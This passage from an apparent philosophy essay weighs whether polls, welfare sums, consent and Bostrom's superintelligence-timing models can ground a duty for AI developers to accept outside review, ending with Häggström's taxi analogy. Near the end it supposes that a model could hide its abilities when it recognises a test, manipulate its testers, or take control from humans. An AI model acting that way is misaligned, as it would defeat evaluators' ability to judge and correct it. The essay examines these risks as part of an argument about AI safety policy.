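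The same survey shows how readily people agree with what pollsters propose. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, with 73% support overall, and it was also the most popular among respondents who work in AI. But 52% of those AI workers supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

Many of the polls from 2026 measure fear. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, although AI has changed a lot. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human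 extinction from AI. People can answer "concerned" to Pew's question for reasons other than death, such as expecting to lose their jobs.

Other polls cover policy, including one on a proposal similar to the review requirement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

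None of these polls asked whether people want humanity to survive, so they can't test Dearnaley's guess of 99.9%. They do give some reason to doubt that fear of extinction translates directly into support for a given measure. In a September Public First poll for Politico, 63% of 2,064 American adults thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). At least 15% of respondents therefore saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

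Support for a pause appeared much higher in another poll from the same month. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Likely voters differ from all adults, but the gap between the polls appears on both sides of politics. Among Republicans, 63% backed the bill, while 44% of Trump voters in the Politico poll chose a pause.

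The difference is probably due largely to the alternatives each poll offered. Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose a bill with a regulator at the end of the pause. Public First asked them to choose between two views, and IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, shows that the view in favor of continuing mentioned possible great benefits for humanity. Results were similar in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, where Public First also questioned over 2,000 people per country. Across all six countries, including the United States, support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%, and support for continuing from 31% to 40%.

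The AI Policy Institute's survey isolates this effect better because the same people considered the same three policies in pairs. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.
- Mandatory standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban or that only 21% did. Both results are consistent, since the majority ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But this means the public wants a ban only if it can't have standards instead.

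### The Moral Machine

Researchers had a similar argument about self-driving cars a few years earlier. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from a website where visitors chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. For example, they might have to choose between an old man on the crossing and a child in the passenger seat. Most visitors preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

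A German government commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age or sex. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should also know what the public thinks, because people might reject cars whose choices offended them. They didn't think public opinion had to overrule experts like those on the commission. Noothigattu and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, went further and built a system that settled new dilemmas by predicting how 1.3 million of the website's visitors would vote.

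The philosopher Hubert Etienne attacked the voting system as a danger to democracy. But a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised the most awkward problem for anyone who hoped to follow the results. The website had made visitors choose between the young and the old. When Bigman and Gray let people say that the car should treat both equally, most did. Support for sparing the young, like support for an AI ban, depended heavily on which other options people were given.

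A better survey would still only have shown engineers what people prefer the car to do, not what it ought to do. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains whether a survey collects ten answers or 40 million. Deriving a duty from a poll requires a bridge principle, a further premise that links what people prefer to what ought to be done.

Four such principles seem plausible, and an invented case shows how they differ. A country polls its adults on the review requirement, and 60% favour it mildly while 40% oppose it strongly. The poll leaves out the people most at risk, who live abroad in places where a rogue model could most easily shut down hospitals and power stations. Such a case is plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks,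 and developers and governing bodies as the most responsible for dealing with them. American polls exclude most of the world's public.

### What is good for people

Preferences might matter because they show what is good for the people who have them. A nurse usually knows better than a minister whether a new shift pattern would suit her. The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea a mathematical form, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* before criticising it. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent by giving every outcome x a number, U(x). Suppose society's preferences are equally consistent, and society prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that society's ranking must then be a weighted sum of individual ones:

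U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

He thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should assume she was equally likely to be any of them.

This sum reflects how much people care, unlike a head count. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 people support review and would each gain 1 from it, while the other 40 oppose it and would each lose 3. The total is 60 − 120 = −60, so the country should reject review despite the majority. Now add 20 people abroad who weren't asked and would each gain 10. The total rises to 140, so review should go ahead.

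The best objection is that survey answers may not be about anyone's welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI system that could generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy but much weaker evidence of whether the system should exist. Similarly, some of the 40% may oppose review because it would cost them money, and others because they think it would be bad for the country. We can't measure welfare by adding up these answers. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that people have the same beliefs, but much of the dispute about AI is over how dangerous it is.

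Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot. If a voter favours review only because she thinks the next model could kill her, the danger is the reason for review, and her preference adds little. They conclude that reported preferences are usually just information about what people really care about.

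That seems right to me as a description of most answers about AI policy, though it would be too strong for questions of taste.

 Someone who simply dislikes talking to machines has given a reason that needs nothing behind it.

On this principle, a government may treat strong preferences as evidence of the benefits and drawbacks of review, and it should find out what people abroad would say. The principle creates a duty for developers only if they must do what is best for everyone, and no poll can establish that they must.

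Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest alternatives to simply adding up preferences. A survey could give priority to the people a decision would harm most, partly because they tend to know more about the harm, or it could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These suggestions conflict in the invented case. Priority for those most at risk probably supports review, but the strongest recorded objection comes from the 40%, who would block it. To choose between them, we need to know whose complaint is better, and the strength of a complaint doesn't settle that.

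Later work has mostly extended their criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of which don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) says most widely used AI systems still rest on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training on preferences locks in the ones people held when the data was collected, even though people keep changing their minds. A law based on one month's poll would likewise miss later changes in public opinion.

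### Consent and votes

"Buy-in" suggests a different reason to care about preferences: people are entitled to a say in what others do to them. When Bengio signed, he said the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about our collective future. Having a say could mean either giving consent or exercising democratic authority.

One person's consent doesn't cover anyone else. If your neighbour agrees to an operation, the surgeon still may not operate on you. So if 60% of a country were happy to let developers release models without review, they could accept the risk for themselves but not for the other 40%, let alone for people abroad. Whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent is a separate moral question that we can't settle with a poll.

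A majority can have authority over people who don't consent, but that authority comes from a procedure in which citizens hear that a decision is coming, argue about it, vote, and can reverse the result later. The AI Policy Institute's respondents were members of online panels who answered a questionnaire over two days in June and had no reason to think they were making law.

If the country's legislature passed the review requirement, a 60% majority would normally be enough, however strongly the minority felt, provided the law didn't violate anyone's rights. Developers there would then have a legal duty to comply. With only the poll, a politician could say that the law would be popular. The people abroad had no vote, but they have little to complain about because this law protects them. They would have a much stronger complaint if the majority had voted to let developers release models without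 review.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest relying on agreements instead of adding up preferences. Their proposal is about how AI systems should make decisions, but it also fits rules for developers. An arrangement is good if the people it affects would accept it because each of them gains. One formula they use, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the gains instead of adding them. A deal that gives two groups gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) is then better than one that gives them 9 and 1 (product 9), although the total gain is smaller.

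The 40% wouldn't agree to a rule that only burdens them. They might accept it in exchange for a deadline that stops reviewers from holding up a model for a year. Bargaining like this is a sensible way to improve the rule, but there is a problem with deriving duties from it. The formula measures each group's gain relative to what would happen without a deal. If developers may endanger everyone until there is a deal, they can demand something in return for stopping. But the argument was supposed to settle whether they may endanger everyone in the first place.

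### When millions of people agree

A large majority might also be evidence that something is right, just as agreement among many witnesses is evidence of what happened. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how strong this evidence can be. Suppose 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 55% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong just as often.

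How much weight public preferences deserve therefore depends on whether people tend to be right about AI and whether they make their mistakes independently. Bryson Gillette's survey offers a little evidence on the first point. Of the respondents who knew most about what AI can do, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But the knowledge test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so some people may have scored higher because they find AI alarming.

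Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give a reason to doubt that errors in people's values are independent. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are in the same position, because natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

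If this is right, agreement among millions of people may be no better evidence than agreement among millions who took the same pill. The wish to survive is an obvious candidate for this doubt, because evolution would have given it to us whether or not human survival was worth anything.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some of them also apply to only some of our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone. On their view, my fear for my own life would count for less, but my concern for strangers, including the people abroad whom the pollsters ignored, would count as much as before.

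Following the result of a referendum wouldn't avoid the problem either. Dale and Saad point out that evolution may have shaped which procedures seem fair to us and whose preferences we think of including. If a country leaves foreigners out because its people evolved to favour their own group, the omission is suspect. Another response is that what is right depends on human attitudes, so evolution can't have led us away from it. But people might drop some of those attitudes after learning where they came from, and then it isn't clear which attitudes should count.

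Dale and Saad don't conclude that we should discard human values. They think a powerful AI system should err towards changing its values too little, much as a child with a long life ahead must above all avoid adopting goals that would destroy it. They propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. The same reasoning gives some support to the Statement's demand for broad agreement before an irreversible step, whether or not the public is wise. But it assumes that waiting is safer than acting, which Dale and Saad admit isn't always true.

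In the invented case, a 60% majority is therefore weak evidence that developers ought to accept review. The 40% may feel strongly because they understand the technology or because they profit from it, and the people best informed about the danger may not have been polled. If developers have a duty to accept review, they had it before the poll. The poll could only help them discover that duty, and its result would justify no more than taking the possibility seriously.

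### Polls as a guide for advisers

The least ambitious principle is that an adviser can learn from polls which goals people have. The adviser can then explain how to achieve them, as Dearnaley did for readers who don't want everyone to die. Awad and colleagues used their results in roughly this way when they warned policymakers about a public backlash.

The public has conflicting goals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 American adults. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. An adviser can't tell them how to achieve both goals without knowing what China will do, or which goal they would give up if they had to.

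In the invented case, an adviser can also help both sides, by telling the 60% to lobby for review and telling the 40% how to defeat it. A politician who wants to win the next election should probably side with the majority, unless the 40% care so much more about review that they are more likely to base their votes on it. A developer who opposes review learns from the majority's support only that review may soon become law.

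The public preferences that the Statement appeals to would bind developers to the review requirement only if a body with legitimate authority over them responded by making the requirement law. The law would bind developers who disagreed with it, but not those in other countries. If voters changed their minds and the legislature repealed the law, the duty would lapse, even if the models were as dangerous as before.

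## Nick Bostrom's calculation of what existing people stand to gain

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks at what is good for people now alive, which polls of what they want cannot show. He calculates how long they could expect to live if someone launched superintelligence at various dates. In many of his cases they should want it soon, even at a risk of extinction that most people would find appalling. People who call for AI safety usually assume instead that our interest in staying alive counts in favour of caution.

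### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas all of us are going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

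Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. He might die during surgery, or it might give him many years of better health. A sensible patient asks how dangerous the operation is, how long he can wait, and whether a better surgeon might be available by then. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, we should ask the same questions about launching it.

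Bostrom puts explicit limits on the argument. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only if they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice he counts only people alive now, which excludes the future generations his earlier work did much to draw attention to. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the cosmic host. And he denies that the analysis supports any particular policy by itself, since nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it could backfire.

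### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average living person has 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

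Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Failure gives people no more years and success gives them 1,400, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − p > 0.029, so p has to be below about 97%.

The limit is much lower if success brings smaller gains. Suppose that superintelligence improved medicine but did not affect ageing, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40. The condition would then be (1 − p) × 60 > 40, which still allows a chance of killing everyone, p, of up to about 33%.

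### When it pays to wait

Launching the system now might be better than never launching it, but worse than launching it in five years. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives the average person an expected 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years. After a year's wait the risk is 45%, but the average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. Waiting is still better, because it gives 0.975 × 0.55 × 1,400, or about 751 years, plus most of the year spent waiting. If the risk started at 5%, the same delay would cut life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,305, because it would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

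People should keep waiting until another year of safety work would lose them as much expected life as it gains them. In the 50% case, this takes 9.4 years. If faster progress halves the risk every year, the wait shortens to 3.9 years. Very slow progress can shorten it too. If the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, waiting reduces it so little that it is best to launch at once.

Bostrom then changes the value his models assign to a year of life. The table shows the best waiting times from his models, and each column includes the changes made in the columns to its left.

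| Starting risk and yearly fall | All years count equally | Later years discounted by 3% a year | Life twice as good after success | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

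Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count for about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count for about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as carrying on as we are, so the break-even risk in the simplest model drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after success is also twice as good, the break-even risk is about 72%.

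The last column accounts for people's caution about risking their lives. Few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining years and tails killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the discounted number of years to the power 0.74, so that twice as many years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. The coin toss is then a bad bet, because a 50% chance of 1.67 is worth less than a certain 1. With this adjustment, the break-even risk falls to about 61%.

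If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best time to wait before launching it could be zero or 29 years, depending only on how much someone cares about the later part of a very long life. Two people could agree about every fact and both want to live, yet one should want superintelligence now and the other in the 2050s. Even in the cautious version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

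### Hurrying towards AGI and then pausing

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after someone builds AGI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers will finally have the real system to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, and then progress slows. The best pause before deployment is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach AGI quickly and then take their time before deploying it widely.

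The review requirement would apply at about the right moment, when a developer has a finished model and wants to release it. Bostrom also gives some support to making release depend on evidence. He adds a series of tests to his calculation, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, but they improve the expected result in all eight of his scenarios. In the one just described, where the starting risk is now unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, because people can stop waiting when a system keeps passing.

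Bostrom points out that testing helps only if the people in charge act on the results. Compulsory outside review is one way to make them do so. He thinks a law that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that it would be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. He also worries that badly designed rules would produce box-ticking, or push the work towards less careful developers and countries. A supporter of the review requirement could accept all of these objections, because they apply to a bad review system.

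### Three meanings of "survival"

When people appeal to survival, they might mean their own survival, the survival of everyone now alive, or the continuation of humanity. Most people want all three, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing, but something can promote one without promoting another. A bunker that protected 10,000 people from any disaster would help humanity continue but do almost nothing for everyone else. A drug that stopped ageing but made everyone sterile might let people now alive live for centuries, but humanity would end when they died.

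The difference matters a great deal for outside review. Suppose, as in the invented example at the beginning, that review cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, and that the AI under review is a superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching it without review gives people an average of 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years of life. Launching it after review gives 0.98 × 1,400 = 1,372 years, but only to people who are still alive at launch. How long a delay people should accept depends on how soon they would die without the superintelligence.

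Humanity as a whole can wait much longer. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of realising its potential. This is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Ordinary deaths make no difference, because other people are born. Delay is harmful only because something else, such as a nuclear war, might end humanity first. The last row of the table is based on an assumed risk of 0.2% a year that this happens.

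| Whose survival | Longest delay worth accepting for review |
|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | just under 4 months |
| The average living person, with 40 years left | about 15 months |
| A person with 60 years left | just under 2 years |
| Humanity | about 15 years |

A three-year review would be bad for the average person alive today but good for humanity. An elderly executive who opposed it and a student who wanted a faster one could both truthfully say they were trying to survive. So the first premise of the everyday argument, that everyone wants humanity to survive, can't be replaced with the more obvious claim that everyone wants to live. That claim supports a much weaker rule, which would hold reviewers to a strict deadline.

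Bostrom notes this conflict between age groups, and adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If we give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral philosophers think we should, the best launch date is probably earlier. It would be later if about 70 years is a full life and more years add little, because the old would then gain little from success, while the young could lose years that matter. Bostrom suspects that this view of a full life is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

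### People want more than long lives

In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about things the calculation omits. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, and added that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He had left people's wish that the world not end to an analysis of extinction risk, which he might never write.

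The reply about parents and children is fair but limited. Nothing obvious on the other side offsets concern for people who are not yet born, and even a little of that concern changes the results greatly. Another commenter reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect 1,008 more years, down from 1,120. On Bostrom's formulas, the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. But the sacrifice would be very uneven, because about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch, most of them presumably old.

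A harsher critic compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others to avoid it. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. The charge of selfishness isn't quite fair, since Bostrom counts every living person's life equally. But the point about earlier generations is a good one, because we are the future people they would have ignored. Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He sees it as one of several moral views that each get some say in a "moral parliament".

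One commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their family and their friends, and pointed to falling birth rates. Falling birth rates show at most that people don't want many children. Someone with no children can still be horrified by the thought that nobody will be alive in 2150. If Scheffler is right that our projects depend on later generations, existing people would lose something from extinction that counting their own years of life leaves out.

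The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about the whole calculation in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that most people's preferences differ greatly from the single-minded concern with personal well-being that Bostrom assumes. If an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, Häggström expects they would think the questioner was on drugs, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

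A defender could say that people are confused about what they really want, and that their true preferences fit the model. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He accepts some paternalism, but not a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives. He is surely right about how people would answer, though the answer may partly reflect disbelief that anyone could offer them 1,000 years. In any case, one can calculate what people stand to gain without making the choice for them. A doctor can tell a patient that surgery would raise his life expectancy, and the patient can still refuse because he wants to be at his daughter's wedding next week. Bostrom told his LessWrong critics much the same thing, that he was analysing the trade-offs and not deciding who should make the choice.

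### The 1,400 years and the 97%

Several readers thought that the result depended mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. One pointed out that Bostrom could have picked a million years or a billion, and then almost any risk would be worth taking. Bostrom admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said he only wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that his later models don't depend on it in the same way. This holds with a 3% discount rate, because even an endless life then counts for only about 33 years, so the break-even risk rises from 44% to no more than about 45%. But a reader who rejects discounting, as many philosophers do, can't use this reply.

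The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 billionaires would. Suppose, more optimistically, that the treatments reach 1% of people and the rest still have 40 years. The average after success is then about 54 years, and launching raises average life expectancy if the risk is below about 25%. But for the other 99% of people, *any* risk makes things worse unless their lives improve in some other way, so a higher average doesn't show that launching is in each person's interest.

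The comparison with never launching superintelligence may also be too simple. Commenters asked why Bostrom gave so little attention to other ways of living longer, such as anti-ageing medicine or freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, and his own models support this. If AGI is available now and the risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at current death rates, but 6.3 years if medicine has already made 1,400-year lives possible. He was pessimistic about both alternatives, because technical progress on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. Another reader pointed out that the model treats immediate death as the worst outcome, although a powerful AI system, or its owners, might keep people alive in servitude. Adding outcomes worse than death would lower the break-even risk.

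Another objection concerned what the 97% means. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that p could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One commenter imagined an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years, and noted that it scores exactly the same in the simplest model as a 97% risk of killing everyone. Almost everybody would call the offer monstrous. The gamble looks worse, if anything, because nobody is left to rebuild if it fails.

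Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant that a 97% risk is acceptable. The figure is only the point below which launching raises life expectancy, and the simplest model ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. This is a reasonable clarification, but he can't put all the blame on his readers, because his own table of these break-even points is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

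### Paying for safety with money

Bostrom argues for hurrying because people die while they wait. This argument does not apply to safety work that costs money but takes no extra time, such as hiring more researchers or checking a model while the developer is still building it. In his simplest model, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years of life to the average person. Even if superintelligence would not lengthen anyone's life, the same reduction would be worth 0.4 years.

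In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI technology that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. If that risk were 1%, the total risk would be just under 10% over 10 years and about 33% over 40 years. Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. People who are already comfortable have good reason to stop early, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and is worth nothing to them if they die. The planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because people then stand to gain longer lives as well as more consumption.

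The same reasoning can support spending on safety. Robert Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that as societies get richer, extra goods matter less to people while extra years of life remain valuable, so health takes a growing share of spending. Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, it can be best to slow economic growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

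Suppose Maria would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and ten times as much to avoid ten times the risk. Removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction this year would then be worth $10,000 to her, even if she cared about nobody else, including future generations. If outside review removed that risk for $200 per person without a long delay, a country of people like Maria would be foolish not to pay for it. But if review delayed a cure for ageing by several years, some of them would have a strong selfish reason to oppose it.

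Bostrom's calculation of what is good for existing people makes review a duty only when combined with a moral principle linking what is good for them to what developers must do. One such principle is a form of consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes) that counts only existing people. Under that principle, every developer would have a duty to follow the review requirement as long as review saved more expected life than the delay lost. The duty would lapse if review became too slow or stopped making models safer, and a developer might then have a duty to release the model without it.

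## Olle Häggström's taxi and the duty to justify risks to those who bear them

Olle Häggström criticised Bostrom for never mentioning consent, repeating a demand from his earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). The paper asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Real passengers would refuse, even if characters in a film might agree.

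The driver would die in the crash too, so presumably all four people in the car want to survive. That shared goal doesn't stop him from wanting to jump, and it doesn't explain why jumping would be wrong once the passengers have refused. It would be just as wrong if he didn't mind dying, because he would still be risking their lives for a trivial gain, and they would have good reason to object. If something similar is true of AI developers, they could have a duty to be careful that doesn't depend on what they want.

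Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman hoped to give many millions of people a useful product. The risk was that the model might take control of the world from humans and perhaps kill everyone. Häggström concedes three differences, but thinks they all strengthen Altman's duty of restraint.

The first is that the passengers know the risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new model. This partly supports Häggström, because a driver who can't see how wide the gap is has more reason to stop, but the true risk from GPT-5 could also have been far below 1%.

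Releasing an AI model also puts far more lives at risk than jumping the bridge, and its potential benefit is far larger. Häggström thinks the extra lives at risk matter more than the extra benefit, but that is less clear than it looks. Eight billion people is two billion times as many as the four in the taxi. Multiplying the taxi's benefit by two billion as well would save everyone on Earth five minutes, and a good AI model might well save people more time than that. At the same level of risk, releasing the model could be a slightly better trade-off than jumping the bridge, though still a terrible one.

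The last difference clearly supports Häggström, because the taxi driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman had asked hardly any of the people whose lives he might be risking.

Häggström's historical precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some of the physicists had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research. In both cases the people in charge went ahead without settling the question.

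### The Faust parameter

No sensible rule can require zero risk. Häggström wouldn't object if the driver suggested a manoeuvre with a fatality risk of 10⁻³⁰, which is far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. So a release must be acceptable below some level of risk, but that level is hard to specify.

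One in a million may sound low enough. But with 8 billion people,

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

so a release with that risk kills 8,000 people in expectation. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm. Blaise Pascal used reasoning of this kind to argue that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, and philosophers still disagree about when it is valid.

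The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which someone would let AI development continue. He says that Aaronson also hoped AI might save us from other dangers.

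Some readers took the 2% as a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said it was one. When he did make a forecast, he gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

Like consent, a Faust parameter covers only the person who gives it, so Aaronson's 2% doesn't entitle anyone to impose that risk on others. Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from OpenAI's competitors. The chance that humanity survives n releases is then 0.98ⁿ. It is about 82% after 10 releases and 49% after 35, at which point extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk over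 35 releases at 2%, each one would have to carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. These figures assume that every release brings a new danger. The total risk grows more slowly if a new model is dangerous mainly in ways that its harmless predecessor would already have revealed.

Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Others may dispute that estimate, but he thinks that before deploying a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

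He doesn't think they can do this with existing tests. No finite set of tests can cover everything a model might meet in use, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that recognises a test can hide its abilities, so testers have to trust the model before they can trust the results. They also have to run it before they know it is safe, and a model that is good at manipulating people might manipulate the testers. If Häggström is right, honest reviewers would have to turn down every sufficiently powerful model, and the review requirement would work as a ban until somebody invented better methods.

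### Asking eight billion people

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks of a treatment and the patient may refuse it. The taxi driver's question to his passengers is a rough version of this. If the same rule applied to AI, everyone on Earth would have to be asked, and a single refusal would stop the release. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals.

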